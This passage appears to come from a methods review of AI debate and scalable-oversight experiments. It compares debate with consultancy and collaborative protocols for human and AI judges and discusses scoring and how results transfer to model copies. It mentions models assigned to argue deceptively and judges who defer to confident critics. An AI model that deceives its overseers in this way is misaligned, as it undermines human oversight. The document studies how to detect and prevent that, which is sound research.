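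Debate's advantage over consultancy returned with better-prepared models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. They gave the transcripts to human and AI judges. The human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 76% and 54% for the AI judges.

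Human and AI judges rank the protocols in the same order, but the gap is more than twice as large for the AI judges. Someone who planned a human experiment from the AI result would recruit about 73 judges per protocol, but detecting the human gap takes about 220 per protocol if each gives one verdict. Khan and colleagues were able to use only 21 trained judges because each judged many debates, for a total of 953 verdicts in the final phase.

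Both studies used science fiction stories that the judge could not read. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with models in every role. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's side. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, consultancy did better on the reading tasks, and the two protocols were about equal on the rest. A model that chooses its own side is usually right, so a judge can do well by believing it. With debate, however, judges noticed far more often when the AI had chosen the wrong answer.

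The participants were the same in those two results. Human experiments nearly always assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and a ranking obtained that way may not hold for an AI that can choose which answer to argue for.

### Human and AI judges in 2026

Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges and consultancy did not, but the evidence is weaker than the debate group's 16-point rise in accuracy suggests. That group started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so about half of its rise could be a return to chance. After reading, it was nine points ahead of the consultancy group, which had fallen from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 judges, and with so few people a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in four.

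The AI judges in the same study followed a different pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debates and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancies, so neither protocol helped it and debate was not clearly better than consultancy. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, but the researchers did not test it on consultancies.

The models began at about 85%, probably because they knew most of the facts from training, whereas the people had to learn them from the debaters. The comparison therefore doesn't show that debate helps people but not models. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information. If so, replacing a human judge with a model also changed the task, because the model probably needed less information from the debaters.

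| Study | Debaters or consultant | Judges | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | People | 58% | 49% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 77% |

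Debate is ahead in five of the six rows and never far behind, which is fairly encouraging for rankings obtained without substitutes for copies, resets or replay. Its lead ranges from 2 to 22 points, so the size of the lead with one set of participants is a poor predictor of its size with another.

In the same experiments, Carro and colleagues also compared several ways of combining judges. Weighting votes by each judge's confidence worked best for both people (65.3%) and panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges (55.3%), although the gain for the AI panels may be due to chance.

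People and models can also agree on an order while giving different scores. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models' ratings of debate speeches matched human ratings about as well as human ratings matched one another, but strong models gave lower scores than people did. This doesn't affect a ranking if the judge is equally strict with both protocols, but it can distort the ranking if the judge is stricter with one than the other.

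### Shorter debates and cooperative ones

Two recent comparisons challenge the debate format itself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges. The baseline is a proposer who explains a solution without a critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and found that debate helped in five of eight combinations of task and models.

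A critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In one judge-critic pair that did not benefit, the judge working alone had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts examined. With the critic, the figure fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion. Nobody has measured this for human judges, who could do the same when an expert sounds confident.

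In the pairs that benefited, nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who saw only the proposer's solution and that opening did about as well as judges who also read the rebuttals. Evidence from human judges gives some reason for caution about leaving rebuttals out of a human study. In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Another round might not have corrected those verdicts, and testing whether it would requires an experiment that assigns people to short and long debates.

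The critic in these experiments could also agree with the proposer. A reader who had worked on earlier debate studies objected that the setup "sounds like a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version was not adversarial. Rebuttals may matter more against a debater who tries to deceive, as dishonest debaters do in human experiments.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, go further and remove the competition between the models. Two models that gave different answers look for the exact point on which they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer. Across 12 combinations of task, judge and consultants, weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, 49.2% with debate and 57.0% after reading two independent arguments. The method beat debate in ten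 of the 12 combinations. With stronger judges, however, debate did better by about three points.

An experimenter can learn little from this ranking about untrustworthy systems. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted their shared answer nearly every time, so the outcome depended mostly on the consultants. Always choosing the better consultant in each pair would have given 64.6%, slightly more than the method achieved. People could take part in this protocol without copies or resets, but a participant told to lie could pretend to be persuaded or refuse ever to be, and the experiment would then test behaviour that its designers had assumed would not occur.

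### Whether judge accuracy is the right score

All these rankings use the judge's verdicts. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that this is the wrong measure if the aim is to reward a system for honesty. Its example is a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When free to choose answers to school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore beat most real protocols on accuracy, although it involves no oversight.

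They propose to measure how much better an agent does by telling the truth. The agent argues once for the true answer and once for the false one. Let p<sub>true</sub> be the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the agent argues for it, and p<sub>false</sub> the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the agent argues for that. The agent score difference is

log p<sub>true</sub> − log p<sub>false</sub>.

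If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, the judge believes both completely, so the difference is zero.

A small trial with 100 problems used a version of the score based on squared errors, which runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored about 1.4, a judge with no help scored 1.2, and the four forms of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. If consultancy is worse than no help, outscoring it is weak evidence that a protocol helps the judge. Kenton and colleagues made a similar point about accuracy in 2024, noting that consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Experimenters should therefore include judges who answer without help, as well as consultancy.

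The argument is right about training, where the reward matters more than the verdict, but it is less relevant to someone who only wants correct answers from today's models. The score depends on how well the agent can imitate a liar, so GPT-4's weakness as a dishonest consultant would distort the score too.

In a simultaneous debate between two copies of a model, the score difference and the judge's score measure the same thing, because the judge reads the same debate whichever side the experimenter counts as the agent. Two people, unlike two copies, can differ in skill, so the experimenter can mistake one debater's skill for an advantage of honesty unless the same people switch sides between questions.

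The choice of score can also change how far one protocol leads another. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. They chose it because a judge who approves every solution scores well on accuracy when most solutions are right. In one of their settings, such a judge would be 60.8% accurate but score only 0.378 in macro-F1. The reader who questioned their format also worried that macro-F1 favours whichever protocol makes verdicts more evenly balanced. With one pair of models on mathematics, debate led by 15.5 points in macro-F1 and by 2.5 in accuracy. Elasky and colleagues recalculated their results with a measure on which any random judge scores zero, and debate still led in the same five settings. A human experiment can avoid most of this dispute by making exactly half of the answers correct.

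### Whether failures transfer better than successes

Filan argued that if people can break a protocol, an AI certainly could. On this view, an experimenter should take a failure with people seriously but treat a success as provisional, because the participants may not have looked hard enough for a way to break the protocol. Michael and colleagues say their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily, which may partly explain their 84% result.

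The history of debate experiments is a reason to doubt the first half of that advice. Anyone who took the 2022 results to mean that debate fails would have abandoned it a year before human debaters made it work. Even in 2023, the honest debater failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong. More capable debaters should make that mistake less often. In the invented example, questioning fails at an h of 40% for a reason that would not exist with copies.

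A low score is therefore weak evidence by itself. The experimenter has to read the debates that the honest side lost and check whether the dishonest debater's winning move would have worked against a real copy. The blind challenge in teams of two would not have worked, because it exploits Ben's guess, and the original rule involves no guess. If an honest team lost because Anna misread Alice's sentence, that loss also comes from the substitute. But a critic who waits until the last turn to attack, as the one in the July 2026 training experiment did, exploits a rule that is the same for every kind of participant. Obfuscated arguments don't depend on the substitute either.

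Successes can carry over well if the substitute's faults all worked against the winning protocol. In the example, accuracy falls as h rises, so if questioning wins with partners who disagree 20% of the time, it should win by more with copies that disagree 2% of the time.

That holds only if dishonest partners contradict each other at the same rate when they are copies, and they may not. Some of the contradictions between people come from ordinary differences between them, whereas copies of a model tend to give matching answers even without communicating. If dishonest copies disagree only 10% of the time instead of 50%, accuracy with near-perfect honest copies is 72%, compared with 70% without questioning. A test using human partners with an h of 20% would have shown 75%, and most of that five-point gain would have come from using people in place of copies.

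So whether a result carries over from people to AI depends more on the kind of evidence than on whether the protocol won or lost. A specific trick that works for a reason anyone can understand is likely to carry over. A difference in average accuracy, in either direction, needs the checks below.

### Checks to run before trusting a ranking

The most useful check is to measure h and d in a pilot study, then use the formula to see whether the ranking would stay the same if h fell to the level expected of copies. The pilot also shows how uncertain the answer is. If honest partners disagree on 20 of 100 questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 13% to 29%. With a at 70% and d at 50%, the predicted accuracy then lies between about 70% and 79%, too wide a range to tell whether questioning helps much. Using 400 questions would halve the uncertainty.

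The experimenter should also test whether Anna's ignorance of the later debate helps the judges. In an extra condition, Anna reads everything, including Bob's attack, and then answers his question. The debate still has a second person, a pause and an additional answer, but Anna no longer resembles a frozen copy. If judges do as well in this condition as when she has read only the earlier part, the benefit came from something other than her ignorance, and the experiment has not shown that freezing a debater is useful.

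Running the substitute on language models beside true copies tests it more directly. When a program replays a debate from an ambiguous statement, with no questions in one version and questions to a frozen copy in another, the experimenter can add two versions that imitate the human substitutes:

1. Bob questions a different model, which has read the debate up to the statement and Alice's notes, as Anna would have.
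2. Bob questions the live Alice under the backtracking rule, with both debaters remembering the abandoned rounds.

The model partner should come from a different developer than Alice, because a second instance of the same model would share most of Alice's habits and be too much like a copy. If questioning a copy and questioning a partner both beat asking nothing, by similar margins, the ranking obtained with people becomes more believable. If the copy helps and the partner does not, a null result with human partners is no evidence against copies. Distinguishing 84% from 75% takes about 315 debates in each version, which is practical with AI judges. The experimenter still has to compare h for model partners with h for human partners, since people may misunderstand one another more or less often than two models do.

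A ranking is also more credible if the leading protocol's advantage grows with the participants' skill. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, so debate's lead widened. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found a weaker trend on other tasks. An experiment with people can check for this by comparing novice debaters with experienced ones. If protocol A leads among novices but not among experts, there is no reason to expect it to lead among even more skilled debaters.

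Judges need checking as well. Before the debates, the judge and the honest debater should each answer some questions alone, to confirm that the debater knows something the judge doesn't. Afterwards, the experimenter can count how often the judges' written reasons show them checking a claim against the evidence, and how often they merely repeat it.

If models act as judges, the experimenter should keep every raw answer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes paired AI judges whose accuracy appeared to rise by up to 32 points after they debated each other. The program had recorded any first answer it could not read as "A" without saving the original text, so nobody could tell how much of the rise came from better judgement and how much from later answers being readable.
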